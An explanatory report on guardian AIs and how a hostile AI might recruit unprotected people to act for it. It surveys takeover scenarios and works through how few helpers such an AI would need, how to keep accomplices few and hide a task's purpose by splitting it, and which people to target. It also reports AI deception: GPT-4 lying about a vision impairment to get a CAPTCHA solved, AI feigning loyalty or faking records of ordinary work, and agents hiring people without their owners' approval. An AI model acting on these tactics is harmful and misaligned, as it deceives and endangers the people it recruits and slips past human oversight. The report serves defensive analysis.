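# Gaps in guardian AI coverage and the recruitment of unprotected people by hostile AI

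## What is a guardian AI, and who counts as unprotected?

A guardian AI is an AI assistant that works for one person and warns them of attempts to manipulate them, or blocks those attempts. Interest in the idea has grown as AI systems have become better at persuasion and have begun to act for long stretches without supervision. If one of these systems pursued aims that most people would resist, it might still need to recruit people for tasks that software cannot do, such as signing for a parcel, walking into a building or plugging in a device. Guardian AIs could make recruitment harder, but only among people who have one.

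A *hostile AI* here is an AI system that pursues aims most people would resist and seeks human help without honest disclosure. Its aims may come from a fault in training or from a criminal who put the system to work. A company's AI booking agent that hires a photographer and truthfully states what the pictures are for is not hostile. A *helper* is anyone who does something a hostile AI needs done, whether knowingly, like a convert who packs a box for it, or unknowingly, like a courier who delivers the box with no idea what it contains.

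### Two proposals

Two recent proposals show what a guardian might look like. Both are designs, and neither has yet become a product.

*Design Sketches* (2026), which the research organisation Forethought calls a rough research note, describes "guardian angels" as one of five imagined tools for better decisions. The guardian would run continuously on top of a person's mail, chat, documents and phone. It would take in recent messages and keystrokes, changes to documents, the names of recipients, calendar pressure and promises the person has already made. Classifiers (programs that sort what they read into categories) would then look for common pitfalls, such as legal, financial or privacy risks, and for signs that the person is tired, rushed or upset. Depending on how serious the problem looks, the guardian might do nothing, show a faint visual cue, ask a question, or give an explicit warning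 with a detailed analysis. It could optionally alert a trusted third party. Forethought sees no component that is obviously out of reach today, but expects a major software project and thinks people will tolerate a guardian only once it is highly reliable.

In the essay *Guardian Angels* (2025, revised 2026), Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, recalls being unable to reach his great-aunt by phone. Her daughter explained that the great-aunt no longer trusted herself with calls because of all the scams, and screened everything through the daughter. Branwen then asked himself why he expected to do any better in a few years.

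Branwen's proposed guardian is a language model that emulates one person. Its developer would train it on that person's emails, chat logs and past sessions until it could predict what the person would say and want. When its predictions were uncertain, it would prompt the person for an answer, and training would continue on the reply so that the same question need not come up again. Its many tasks would include screening all messages for advanced attacks, including campaigns in which many fake sources back each other up. Branwen expects such a model to resist hijacking better than a general chatbot, which serves anyone whose text reaches it and can therefore treat a hostile message as an instruction. A model with one fixed user should treat the same message as data. He offers this as speculation, and it leaves a gap because an attacker could write messages that pose as evidence about what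 the user really prefers. In summer 2026 he was exploring a first prototype based on his own writings, and he knew of no company with an acceptable version. He thinks designers should aim for a system that costs more than $1,000 a month at first, and he does not claim that guardians would solve the larger problem of aligning AI.

Both designs serve the user. Forethought wants to prevent acts that the user could seriously regret, but concedes that people can make decisions that they endorse and that are bad for the world. Branwen goes further and holds that the user's ethics are not the developer's problem. Either kind of guardian might therefore do little to stop a person who would gladly help a hostile AI.

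### What people use now

Existing protection is narrower, and most of it targets fraud. Some Android phones run software that listens to calls and warns of speech patterns common in scams, and a related feature checks text messages. According to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*, the text feature has expanded to more than 20 countries, and the latest phones in the United States, Canada and Britain use a stronger model to catch slow manipulation such as fake job offers and romance scams. Web browsers warn of known phishing pages. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser-based prototype that is closer to a guardian. It watches a conversation with a chatbot and raises an alert when it detects behavior such as flattery, pretended human feelings or a bias toward one brand.

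Many people ask a general chatbot whether something is a scam. OpenAI's newsletter *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* (September 2025) estimated that people worldwide send ChatGPT around 15 million of these "scam checks" a month. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it to run them. Both figures are the company's own estimates. The user has to paste in the message, upload a screenshot or describe the call, so the help reaches only people who already suspect something.

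### Four recruitment routes

A hostile AI could recruit a helper by payment, by deception, through attachment or belief, or by coercion. Intelligence services work with a similar list. *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (Burkett, 2013), an article in the CIA's journal, starts from the mnemonic MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise and ego. MICE does not include deception. It lists the motives of people who agree to spy, whereas a deceived helper may have no motive beyond ordinary politeness.

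AI agents can already recruit people by paying them. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examines RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026 on which AI agents can hire people and pay them through an escrow account. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) found listings there for jobs such as taking a photograph, attending a meeting in person and tasting a food product. Suppose someone accepts forty dollars to photograph the loading entrance of an office block. The pay is fair, the job is legal, and no one has told a lie that a guardian could expose. The guardian could ask who is paying and why. It could point out that burglars use pictures of entrances, but so do insurers and delivery firms, and people would soon switch off a guardian that objected to every such job. If the job is part of a plot, the evidence lies in how it fits with other people's jobs, which one person's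 guardian does not see.

A guardian has far more evidence to use against deception. If an office worker gets a call from "the IT department" asking for a login code, a guardian could compare the number with earlier correspondence, recognise the script, and suggest calling back on a known line. Google describes an IT professional in California whose caller had the right bank number, his name and his address. A warning on his phone made him pause, and he checked his account directly and found no fraudulent charge. One anecdote from the vendor proves little about how often such warnings work, but it shows that they can work by giving the target time to check a factual claim.

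Attachment is harder for a guardian to deal with. A lonely man who has spent months talking to an online friend agrees to receive a parcel for her and post it on. A guardian might recognise the pattern of long affection followed by an odd request, but the man has his own reasons for not wanting to hear about it. People are also bad at noticing milder forms of manipulation, such as flattery. In exploratory results from the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, participants followed the chatbot's steer in 77% of cases involving flattery and flagged only 4% of the flattering messages. Belief raises a further difficulty, because someone who sincerely holds that an AI system deserves its freedom, and acts on that, may not be making a factual mistake.

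A person being coerced usually understands the situation. For example, a stranger might have a clerk's private photographs and threaten to send them to her family unless she copies a file. The guardian can look for signs of a bluff, advise her that giving in may invite further demands, and help her keep evidence for the police, but it cannot get the photographs back. Forethought's option of alerting a trusted third party might help the most, but it is also the step a blackmailed person is most likely to refuse.

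### How recruitment differs from fraud

OpenAI describes the usual scam as a ping (cold contact), a zing (an effort to stir up enthusiasm or panic) and a sting (taking money or information). Recruitment may look the same up to the sting. But fraud victims bear the loss themselves, which OpenAI puts at more than $12 billion for Americans in 2024, while a recruited helper may lose nothing. The photographer earns forty dollars, and the finished plan harms other people, who may include some with excellent guardians of their own.

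This weakens the usual reason for having a guardian. People have reason to buy protection for their savings, but less reason to buy and put up with a device that protects strangers from the errands its owner runs.

It also changes how to count success. Fraud losses grow with each victim, so a measure that prevents half the frauds saves about half the money. A *threshold harm*, by contrast, occurs in full once an attacker has a small fixed number of helpers. Suppose a plan needs three people to collect and pass on three parcels. If protection shrinks the pool of people who would agree from ten thousand to five hundred, the plan still goes ahead, even though a comparable fall in the number of fraud victims would be a major success.

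How well this reasoning applies depends on the job. An *open role* is a task that almost any adult could do, such as forwarding a parcel, so one willing stranger is as useful as another. A *scarce role* needs rare skill or access, such as a key to a particular laboratory freezer. If the few people who hold that key all have good guardians, it may not matter how many others lack one.

### When is a person covered?

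A guardian can stop a recruitment attempt only if the person has one, it is switched on, it monitors the channel the recruiter uses, and the person heeds it. Today's scam warnings can fail in each of these ways.

Whether someone has a guardian AI can depend on their phone and country. According to Google's help page *Use Scam Detection*, its scam call warnings are available only on Pixel phones, from the Pixel 6 on in the United States and from the Pixel 9 on in twelve other countries, though Google has since announced an extension to Samsung's Galaxy S26 in the United States. Owners must also turn the feature on. Google left it off by default to give users control, since call audio is more ephemeral than a stored message, according to its *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*. When the feature is on, it beeps at the start of the call and every few minutes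 afterwards to notify the other party, which may lead some owners to leave it off.

Gaps in what the software monitors are less obvious to the user. The warnings for chat apps work by reading notifications, as Google's *Protect yourself with spam & scam detection on your Pixel phone* explains, and they do not appear while the user is inside the app. They also work only in English. The call feature never runs on calls with the owner's contacts. This rule sensibly protects privacy, but it means the feature won't check calls from a recruiter who has become a friend and whose number the owner has saved. No phone software of this kind helps when a human recruiter comes to the door.

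Two good experiments have tested whether people heed a warning. In one, *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made four decisions with an AI adviser: whom to hire, which fund to buy, which strategy to pitch to a board, and how much file access to give a coding assistant. For each participant, the adviser was secretly adversarial in two of the four tasks. Adversarial advisers succeeded 65.4% of the time, but only 30.4% when a second, weaker model read the conversation and sent the participant private, non-binding advice. The file-access task is the closest to helping a hostile AI, since the adviser sought access to the participant's home directory. In that task, the advice cut the adviser's success rate by 39 percentage points. False alarms also lowered honest advisers' success rate by 8.6 points.

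The experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues gave a weaker result. They had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them. Warnings that participants could dismiss lowered compliance from 71.7% to 53.7%. When participants had to type a reply before continuing, compliance was 63.0%, which was not statistically distinguishable from the rate with no warning. Across all groups, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message, so the dismissible warnings seem to have changed what people did without making them better at spotting manipulation.

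*Coverage*, *c*, is the share of a population with a working guardian in use. Whether a person has a guardian and keeps it on is fairly stable. *Effectiveness*, *e*, is the share of otherwise successful recruitment attempts on a covered person that the guardian stops. It falls when the guardian can't see the channel or the person doesn't listen, and both can change from one approach to the next. The results of Wachowiak and colleagues imply an *e* of a little over one half (35.0 divided by 65.4), and those of Poonsiriwong and colleagues imply about one quarter (18.0 divided by 71.7). These are rough guides at best, because neither experiment involved wages for an errand, blackmail or months of friendship. The second may also be too low, because some participants would have picked the favoured option anyway. *Susceptibility*, *s*, is the share of people who would do the task if they were approached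 without a guardian.

A programme that gave most people a good guardian could therefore prevent a great deal of fraud and still fail against a hostile AI that needs only a few helpers, because the hostile AI could look for them among people without one. Those people might face more approaches than before if attacks shift to them from protected targets (*displacement*), or fewer if protecting others also lowers their risk (*spillover protection*). Even then, the hostile AI may still find enough helpers among them as long as the roles are open.

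## How few human helpers would a hostile AI need?

No one has measured how many helpers a hostile AI would need. The published answers come from imagined scenarios and range from none to a mass movement. They differ mostly because the writers make different assumptions about what AI can already do without people.

### From no helpers to a movement

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) gives one of the lowest answers, though for a coup planned by a person. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. Forethought argues that a head of state, for example, could replace them with AI systems loyal to one person and seize power without winning any supporters. The argument assumes that AI outperforms top human experts in areas such as weapons development and hacking, and that armies and governments already use it. Forethought notes that a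 coup could succeed for a while with AI that only pretends to be loyal and later takes power itself. The plotter would then have been the hostile AI's one human helper, without knowing that the coup would help it take power.

An AI without a patron like that might still need very little human help. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sketched a plan in which the AI has to recruit only one person, whom it could pay, blackmail or fool into doing a small physical job. One recruit is enough because the AI has already made a scientific advance so large that this job sets off the rest of the plan, and because ordinary businesses fill its orders without asking what they are for. The staff who fill those orders are unwitting helpers too, so even this plan involves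 more than one person.

MIRI later quoted the plan in *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, a 2014 forum post that asked readers for takeover routes using less exotic technology. Some readers objected to the exercise. One wanted a couple of pages on the assumed level of technology and the AI's needs and motives before anyone proposed a scenario. Another offered a parody set in 1920, in which an AI takes over the world by doing arithmetic over the telephone. The parody's criticism is fair, because imagined technology can accomplish everything in such a story, and the number of helpers then depends on how powerful the writer has made it.

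Holden Karnofsky's scenario in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, requires no great scientific advance. He supposed that AI systems were only about as capable as people, but that several hundred million copies were running and coordinating against humanity. He asked readers to grant the hostility for the sake of argument. People could switch off the systems' servers, so the systems need premises that nobody will raid. Human allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names, and the authorities would see only a person's lawful property. The AI systems might win these allies by deception or threats, or with a sincere promise of better treatment once AI is in charge. They could also pay the allies with inventions or instructions for making money.

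Karnofsky gives no number, but he thinks a fairly modest site could house a huge population of AI systems, so a few people renting one might be enough to begin with. He also describes a scenario that requires no human helpers, in which the AI systems run freely on their own developer's servers while faking evidence of ordinary work.

The scenario in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) involves far more people. According to SuperSummary's study guide, its fictional AI, Sable, befriends isolated people, runs social media accounts through human proxies, bribes researchers and supplies criminal groups with tools. An intermediary sets up robots for it in a remote barn. Sable also depends on millions of people who never deal with it but keep the power stations and data centres running until robots can take over.

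That crowd of helpers is not the writers' estimate of the minimum. *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, states that the scenario isn't a prediction, and another page of the site explains that the writers chose an especially slow and comprehensible version of the AI's expansion. *Why did you pick this setup?* adds that the story follows one of many routes to the same end. If so, losing any one helper would only send Sable down another route. But this claim rests on the book's general argument that such an AI would outclass people, and the story isn't independent evidence for it.

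*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* (2025), a LessWrong post, describes the AI that needs the most helpers. This AI is good at changing beliefs but runs only in a few large data centres, where people can still shut it down. If it tried to build anything physical, the project would become too big to hide before it was big enough to win. Winning over a few insiders at its own company might split the company unless nearly all the important people came over at once, and outsiders could still intervene. The AI therefore builds a movement that ranges from true believers to opportunists, until switching the AI off would upset a great many people. These followers serve mainly as political cover, so the AI needs a large number of them.

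The post's author is very uncertain about all this and concedes that it requires a long pause in AI progress and something close to a single dominant AI. The author rates the present world two out of ten for having a near-dominant AI, where ten most favours the threat. One objection is that preaching to the public could easily get the AI caught. The author replies that people watch for open threats and are slower to notice gradual changes in belief.

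### Which steps need a person?

The hostile AIs in these scenarios need people for physical work, a legal identity or access. The physical work includes moving a box or connecting a machine. A legal identity matters because a landlord or a bank wants a named person it can hold responsible. Access may be a key, a password or a colleague's trust. Much of what a hostile AI might do requires none of these. In the story by Yudkowsky and Soares, Sable earns lawful wages as a remote freelancer. It gets through job interviews with AI-generated video, so software can sometimes counterfeit an identity.

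The number of people a hostile AI needs also depends on its aim, and it may need far fewer to damage something than to make something or hold on to it. One commenter on MIRI's request brought up Stuxnet, malware that reportedly ruined a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges. The plant's control systems were not connected to the internet, so somebody probably had to carry the malware in on a removable drive. It could break centrifuges, but nobody could have used it to run the nuclear programme and build a weapon. Even an AI that controls an organisation can get staff to obey only within the jobs they recognise as theirs. Another commenter doubted that an AI in charge of a company could do as it liked, since it might negotiate a merger but could hardly tell newly hired scientists to produce nerve gas.

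A hostile AI could get around that limit by hiding a task's purpose, dividing it into pieces that each look ordinary. AI agents can already hire people for errands of this size. But people who do not know what a job is for are bad at fixing it when it goes wrong. If nobody is at a delivery address, an accomplice would wait or try again after dark, but a courier with no stake in the matter would leave the box with a neighbour. The AI could direct the courier by phone, though oddly precise instructions about a cheap parcel might make him curious. Unwitting helpers therefore suit short, standard jobs, and a plan with many unusual steps probably needs somebody who understands at least part of it.

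In the book's scenario, human error mostly helps Sable, as when a security monitor is distracted at the right moment. In reality, human error would also disrupt the attacker's plans. Each extra physical step adds a chance of failure, and fixing a failure may require another helper.

Physical work is also slow because deliveries, leases and building work depend on human working hours, and each week gives someone another chance to notice. A commenter on MIRI's request argued that slowness need not matter to an AI, which could wait fifty years for a safe opportunity. But waiting gives other developers time to build a rival, which is Sable's main worry once it has escaped and gathered resources. An AI still inside its developer's data centre could also be replaced by a newer model.

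Karnofsky expects some warning signs before hostile AI systems act, but he compares the situation to a civil war, in which people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success. His comparison works best for a large population of AI systems that bide their time. Investigators have more to find in advance when a smaller plot requires premises, equipment and several accomplices.

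### Why an attacker may prefer few

Each person who knows about a plot can give it away. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned this familiar idea into a formula, with the aim of showing that huge scientific hoaxes could not stay secret. For a group of constant size, the chance that the secret has leaked after *t* years is

L = 1 − exp{−t × [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]}

Here *N* is the number of people who know the secret and *p* is the chance that any one of them gives it away in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that all of them keep quiet for a year is (1 − p)ᴺ. Subtracting this from one gives the chance that at least one person leaks the secret, which Grimes uses as the yearly rate of fatal leaks. The exponential turns that rate into a probability over *t* years. For small groups the result is close to *N* × *p* × *t*, so doubling the number of people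 roughly doubles the risk.

Grimes estimated *p* from three exposed secrets, assuming that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. The American surveillance programme PRISM involved up to 30,000 people over six years, which implies about 4 leaks per million people per year. A scandal over faulty forensic work at the FBI involved 500 people over six years, which implies 245 per million. At the higher rate, the chance of a leak within a year is 0.24% for a secret that ten people know and 19.5% for one that 1,000 people know. To keep the risk below 5% for five years, a group could have at most 2,521 members at the lower rate and 42 at the higher one.

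The gap is so wide that an attacker can't use the formula to work out how many accomplices are safe. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, gives several reasons to distrust the estimates. Grimes could use only secrets that came out, which may make *p* too high, since nobody knows how many never did. He also counted the staff of whole institutions when far fewer people knew the secret, which makes *p* too low. The three cases differ so much that an average leak rate may mean little. A leak also doesn't always end a conspiracy. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, described the company's cooperation with American surveillance in 2006, but little happened until Edward Snowden produced proof years later.

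Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn't Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* also criticizes the mathematics. It accepts that more people and more time raise the risk of exposure, but argues that Grimes made a basic error. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed the equation for groups that grow or shrink and left the one for constant groups unchanged. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) used the corrected equation. Because the yearly rate can never exceed one, the formula still caps the chance of a leak in the first year at 63%, even if the whole world knows, but this cap makes almost no difference for a dozen accomplices.

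Larger conspiracies are still more likely to be exposed, and Grimes himself suspects that real conspiracies stay secret more because they are small than because their members are unusually discreet. An attacker also has a reason to keep the group small that the formula leaves out, because people who refuse to join may report the approach. An AI that wants thirty accomplices will probably get many more refusals than one that wants three. However, the plot only has to stay secret until the harm is done. Hagen makes this point, drawing on the philosopher David Coady's observation that many conspiracies are exposed only after they succeed. A month-long plot gives its members one-sixtieth as much time to talk as Grimes's five-year example.

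The argument for using few helpers applies mainly to people who know about the plan. Grimes counts only people with adequate knowledge of the deception, and Hagen quotes another philosopher, M R. X. Dentith, who points out that someone can take part in a conspiracy without realising it. If a plan involved two knowing accomplices and fifty unwitting couriers, *N* in the formula would be two. The couriers could not reveal a plan they did not know about, though they would still leave traces, such as payments and camera footage, and one of them might complain to the police about a strange job. The argument therefore gives a hostile AI no reason to limit the number of people it fools.

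### Open and scarce roles

A plan's difficulty depends mostly on the role that the fewest people could fill, because the plan fails if any essential role stays empty. The total number of helpers is therefore a poor guide to how hard the plan is. Ten people who each forward a parcel may be easier to find than one person who can open a particular freezer.

Forwarding a parcel is an open role. Suppose that in a city with a million adults, one in a thousand would do it for the money. That makes a thousand candidates, and if guardians stopped nine in ten of them, a hundred would remain. Protection therefore has to be nearly complete to keep an attacker from filling an open role. When a guardian stops one resident from taking the job, the attacker may just recruit another.

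Now suppose that four people hold keys to the freezer. The attacker needs one of them, so the share of the city that has a guardian hardly matters. Even if most people in the city have guardians, the keyholders might have none, perhaps because the laboratory bans personal devices. Giving all four a guardian would cost very little, and it could be done even if almost nobody else in the city had one.

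Having few keyholders also has drawbacks for the defender. The attacker can study four people far more closely than a thousand, and can wait until one of them falls into debt or does something they could be blackmailed for. The share of keyholders who would give in to months of tailored pressure could be much higher than the share of strangers who would accept an odd job. Coercion may also matter more for roles that few people can fill, since an attacker has little reason to blackmail someone into forwarding a parcel when a stranger would do it for forty dollars.

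A hostile AI would also have more potential helpers if several people could fill the same role. If forty laboratories keep the same material and each has four keyholders, there are 160 keyholders it could try to recruit. A cleaner with a master key may be as useful as a scientist, and a willing recruit could apply for a job in the building, although that would take months. Counting only the official keyholders might therefore lead someone to protect the wrong people.

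Yudkowsky's single helper fills an open role, so that plan is about the worst case for a defence that covers only part of the population. Karnofsky's tenants also fill fairly open roles, since many adults could rent a building. But he also imagines AI systems threatening political leaders and the heads of AI companies, and there are few such people to protect. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* describes a movement whose roles are open but which needs a great many followers. Guardians that kept half of its potential followers away might weaken it badly, but they would barely hinder a plot that needs one courier. However, they would have to counter people's belief in the movement, and believers may be the people least inclined to listen to them.

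### How robots would change the number

Robots would first replace human helpers in physical tasks. Forethought cites a rough estimate by Todd (2025) that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. It adds that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all tasks. A robot that could collect and carry a parcel would remove the need for a courier, but it could not sign a lease or pass a background check. Somebody would also have to buy it, store it and let it into the building, and even Sable's robots reach their barn through a human intermediary.

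While people still make and own the robots, automation would replace many roles that most people could fill with a few that only certain people could. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when these could keep the rest of the army from intervening. That is still hundreds or thousands of soldiers, each of whom might disobey. If robots replaced them, a hostile AI might need only the people who approve the robots' software or accept them into service. Karnofsky describes a similar shortcut, in which people build large numbers of robots with hidden back doors, perhaps unknowingly. Guardians for engineers and procurement officers would then matter more than guardians for the general public.

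Robots that could also build, repair and power one another would remove the need for those people too, and a guardian could then no longer hinder an attacker by denying it human help. Late in the book's scenario, humanoid robots fill the jobs of workers who have died, and Sable no longer has to persuade anyone.

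## Can AI systems already get people to act for them?

AI systems can already get people to run errands, take jobs and give money. Most of the evidence comes from paid work, where the requests were open and usually harmless. Researchers know much less about whether people would do something harmful for an AI, which is what a hostile AI would need.

### Postings on RentAHuman

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* is the fullest study of paid recruitment. On 20 February 2026, less than three weeks after RentAHuman opened, its two researchers downloaded all 303 public job postings on the site. Of these, 204 were submitted through the ordinary web form, probably by people, though software can also operate a browser. Another 52 came in through an API key, which lets any program send requests to the site, and 47 through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI agents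 to outside tools. The study calls these last two channels programmatic, and together they account for 99 postings, or 32.7%.

A programmatic posting need not come from an AI that decided to hire someone. A person can write a short script that posts jobs with an API key, or tell an agent exactly what to post. The median gap between programmatic postings was 240 seconds, against 2,021 seconds for the web form. The busiest MCP account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart, under three names, one of which was "Claude". Some postings asked workers to send their results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer. These patterns make it unlikely that someone typed each posting by hand, but a simple script would leave the same traces as an autonomous agent. An agent that operates a web browser would also be counted as a web user. The figure of 99 is therefore a minimum for automated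 postings, and it is weak evidence of how many AI systems were acting on their own initiative.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* quotes one of the postings that does read like an agent's work. It offers money to anyone who will bring a cold Pepsi to "my human David" at the door of a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30. If an agent wrote it, the agent was running an errand for its owner.

Workers had no reliable way to tell who was employing them. Each posting had a field for the type of poster, which was set to "human" in 300 of the 303 postings, including all 99 from programmatic channels. Accounts could change their display names at will. A guardian reading the posting on a worker's behalf would have seen the same wrong label.

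### How much of the work was abusive?

The two researchers labelled every posting separately, first for whether it raised a security concern and then for the kind of abuse. They agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 on the first question and 0.81 on the second. Cohen's kappa measures agreement after correcting for chance, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. When they could not settle a disagreement, they counted the posting as harmless.

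| Class of abuse | Postings | Median pay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening email accounts in bulk |
| Identity proxy | 4 | $60 an hour | Posing as someone else in job interviews |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Photographing a glacier, with location data |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account |
| Help with login codes | 1 | $60 | Assisting with one-time passcodes |
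| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a crypto exchange through a referral link |

The classes add up to 35 postings, about 12% of the total. But the study counts 51 abusive postings, about 17%, when it tests some simple screening rules, and it does not explain the difference. Both shares are lower than the roughly 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com that earlier research cited in the study found to be abusive. The clients there were people, and workers have long been willing to take this kind of job online.

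Agreement between coders doesn't show that a label is right, and some of these labels are broad. Seven of the twelve reconnaissance postings asked workers to phone a public library, in one case to confirm its opening hours. The researchers also count the Pepsi delivery as a security concern. Their reason is that a worker who checks when a building opens cannot tell a directory update from preparation for a burglary. But this means the study measures how many jobs *could* serve a hostile purpose at least as much as how many did. One posting is harder to explain as harmless, because it asked someone to find a named person in San Francisco and make contact face to face, and it required skill in open-source investigation.

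The most obvious frauds, such as the bulk email accounts and the job interviews, came through the web form, so human fraudsters probably posted them. The researchers say they observed malicious people using the site and only "partially observed" agents with aims their owners hadn't approved. Their evidence for such agents is the Pepsi delivery and an account, apparently run from a coding assistant, that posted seven software and design jobs, perhaps without the programmer's knowledge. Neither case looks hostile, but an AI that outsources its work without asking could spend money on human labour before its owner noticed.

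The study's abstract gives $25 as the median cost per worker for the abusive tasks, but in the body that figure is the median for all the postings, after the researchers removed two joke offers of about a million dollars. Most of the abusive postings fall into classes with medians of $13 or less, so the typical abusive job probably paid less than $25. Payment per worker would hardly matter to a hostile AI that needed one parcel moved, though it does matter to a fraudster who wants a hundred accounts.

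Only 14 of the 303 jobs required the worker to be at a particular place. The rest could be done remotely, often by anyone with a phone.

### Many applicants, few completed jobs

The postings drew 568,948 views and, according to the study's text, 50,953 applications. A table in the study lists only 29,953 applications, and its figures for the three channels add up to the lower total. By either count, the postings averaged about a hundred applicants or more, but the median was 29 and one posting attracted 7,815.

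People also applied for jobs that should have worried them. An advert for opening new email accounts and registering them with a phone service got 87 applications. The request for help with login codes got 79, and an offer of $150 for each verified account at a financial platform got 35. The study describes that last offer as textbook recruitment of money mules, people who let criminals move funds through accounts in their names. An application only shows interest, and some applicants may not have read the advert closely. Still, they applied without anyone having to befriend them or deceive them at length.

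Far fewer people seem to have been hired. The study reports that 295 of the 303 postings, or 97.4%, were filled at least in part, but this must be a mistake, because its own table of statuses lists only 85 as assigned, completed or partly filled. Some postings were for hundreds of workers, and 295 appears to be the number of individual places filled out of the 12,049 offered. That would be a fill rate of 2.4%, though another table puts it at 0.8%. Of the 37 postings marked as completed, 35 had no places filled.

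The researchers suspect that posters were getting work without paying for it. One researcher applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it, sent a screenshot as proof, and was neither accepted nor paid. They call this "engage-then-ghost" and think it is common. One trial can't establish that, and posters who lost interest and closed their adverts would produce the same statistics. If the practice is common, a hostile AI could get small favours free from people hoping to be hired.

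On the day of the download, the website's homepage advertised 12,049 "total bounties", exactly the number of places in the 303 postings, so it had probably counted every place as a job. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) reported more than 590,000 workers and 11,300 active bounties in March, and Semafor reported more than 11,000 job ads. If those figures also count places, there were far fewer separate jobs. A co-founder told reporters that people had completed more than 5,500 jobs by then. Even if a different person did each one, more than 99% of registered workers had done none.

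Reece Rogers of WIRED offered himself for hire to AI agents and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He heard from no one when he advertised himself at $5 an hour, so he applied for jobs. One advert promised $10 for listening to a podcast and tweeting about it, but its poster never replied. An agent called Adi offered $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to the AI company Anthropic on behalf of a start-up. When Rogers hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him. He found this off-putting, which suggests that persistent follow-up can drive away some of the people a recruiter contacts. Rogers concluded that people at AI start-ups were steering many of the supposedly autonomous bots to promote their companies.

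Some physical work did get done. Semafor mentions that an agent helping to run a convention noticed the beer was running low and paid someone to bring more. In March a bot account called Klawfman offered $270 for the release of a captive lobster. According to Futurism's *Liberation Day*, a content creator, Karim Alejandro Vazquez Alvarez, put it back on the ocean floor and filmed its first steps. He later complained that he had not been paid for two days of work, but the people behind the bot said they had sent the money. Futurism adds that none of this was strictly automated, and heise online's *Rent a human* notes that people as well as AI agents write the requests on the site.

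### What became of the platform

RentAHuman is still operating and still gaining workers, though more slowly than at first. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that it had 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of its launch and, by the company's own count, more than 776,000 by July. The company's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, now claims over 787,000 profiles but doesn't give the number of completed jobs.

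*RentAHuman*, the start-up investor Y Combinator's page on the company, lists a team of three and describes work such as recording household chores to train robots, taking photographs in shops and running an "AI-managed laundromat". The company's homepage now offers sign-holding campaigns, design comparisons and user tests, and customers can choose a worker themselves or let an agent choose. Much of this is ordinary gig work for human clients. A hostile AI could still use the site, and ordinary demand might help it by keeping a large workforce ready and making strange jobs look normal.

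A hostile AI would also need a way to pay people. The JURIST commentary, by an Iranian lawyer, reports that payments go through normal cards and bank transfers, although Becher also lists cryptocurrency. When the lawyer signed up from Iran, the site told him that jobs were not available in his country. Such filters reduce the number of available workers, and bank payments leave records that investigators can follow. Neither would stop an AI that could use someone's account in a permitted country.

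### AI managers with human staff

Andon Labs puts AI agents in charge of real businesses. Its agent Luna recruited the staff for Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. According to Good Morning America, Luna wrote a job advert, posted it on Indeed and other sites, invited 20 candidates to phone interviews and made offers to a handful. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs said that Luna sometimes offered someone the job after about three minutes and sometimes rejected people with very good CVs. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, with Andon Labs as their formal employer. An agent running one of the company's cafés found baristas in much the same way.

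These agents are poor managers. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) relays that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the policy it had written, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026) relays a September report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

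However, running a shop is harder than getting one person to do one job, and Luna managed to hire staff. Mona's baristas displayed its strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". They correctly attributed the orders to incompetence and kept working. Employees of a hostile AI might explain away its odd instructions the same way.

But Andon Labs supplied things an AI cannot easily get alone, including premises, money and a legal employer. Candidates who looked into the job would have found a real company behind it. A hostile AI would have to persuade someone to act as its front or invent a company that could pass a background check, though it might need neither to get someone to run a forty-dollar errand.

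### Deception

The best-known case of an AI deceiving a worker comes from a test that OpenAI reported in 2023. GPT-4, with some help from human testers, asked a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. The worker asked, half joking, whether he was dealing with a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and he solved the puzzle. Many current models can solve such puzzles themselves, so the case now matters mainly because a short, plausible lie was enough to get the worker to do a small favour.

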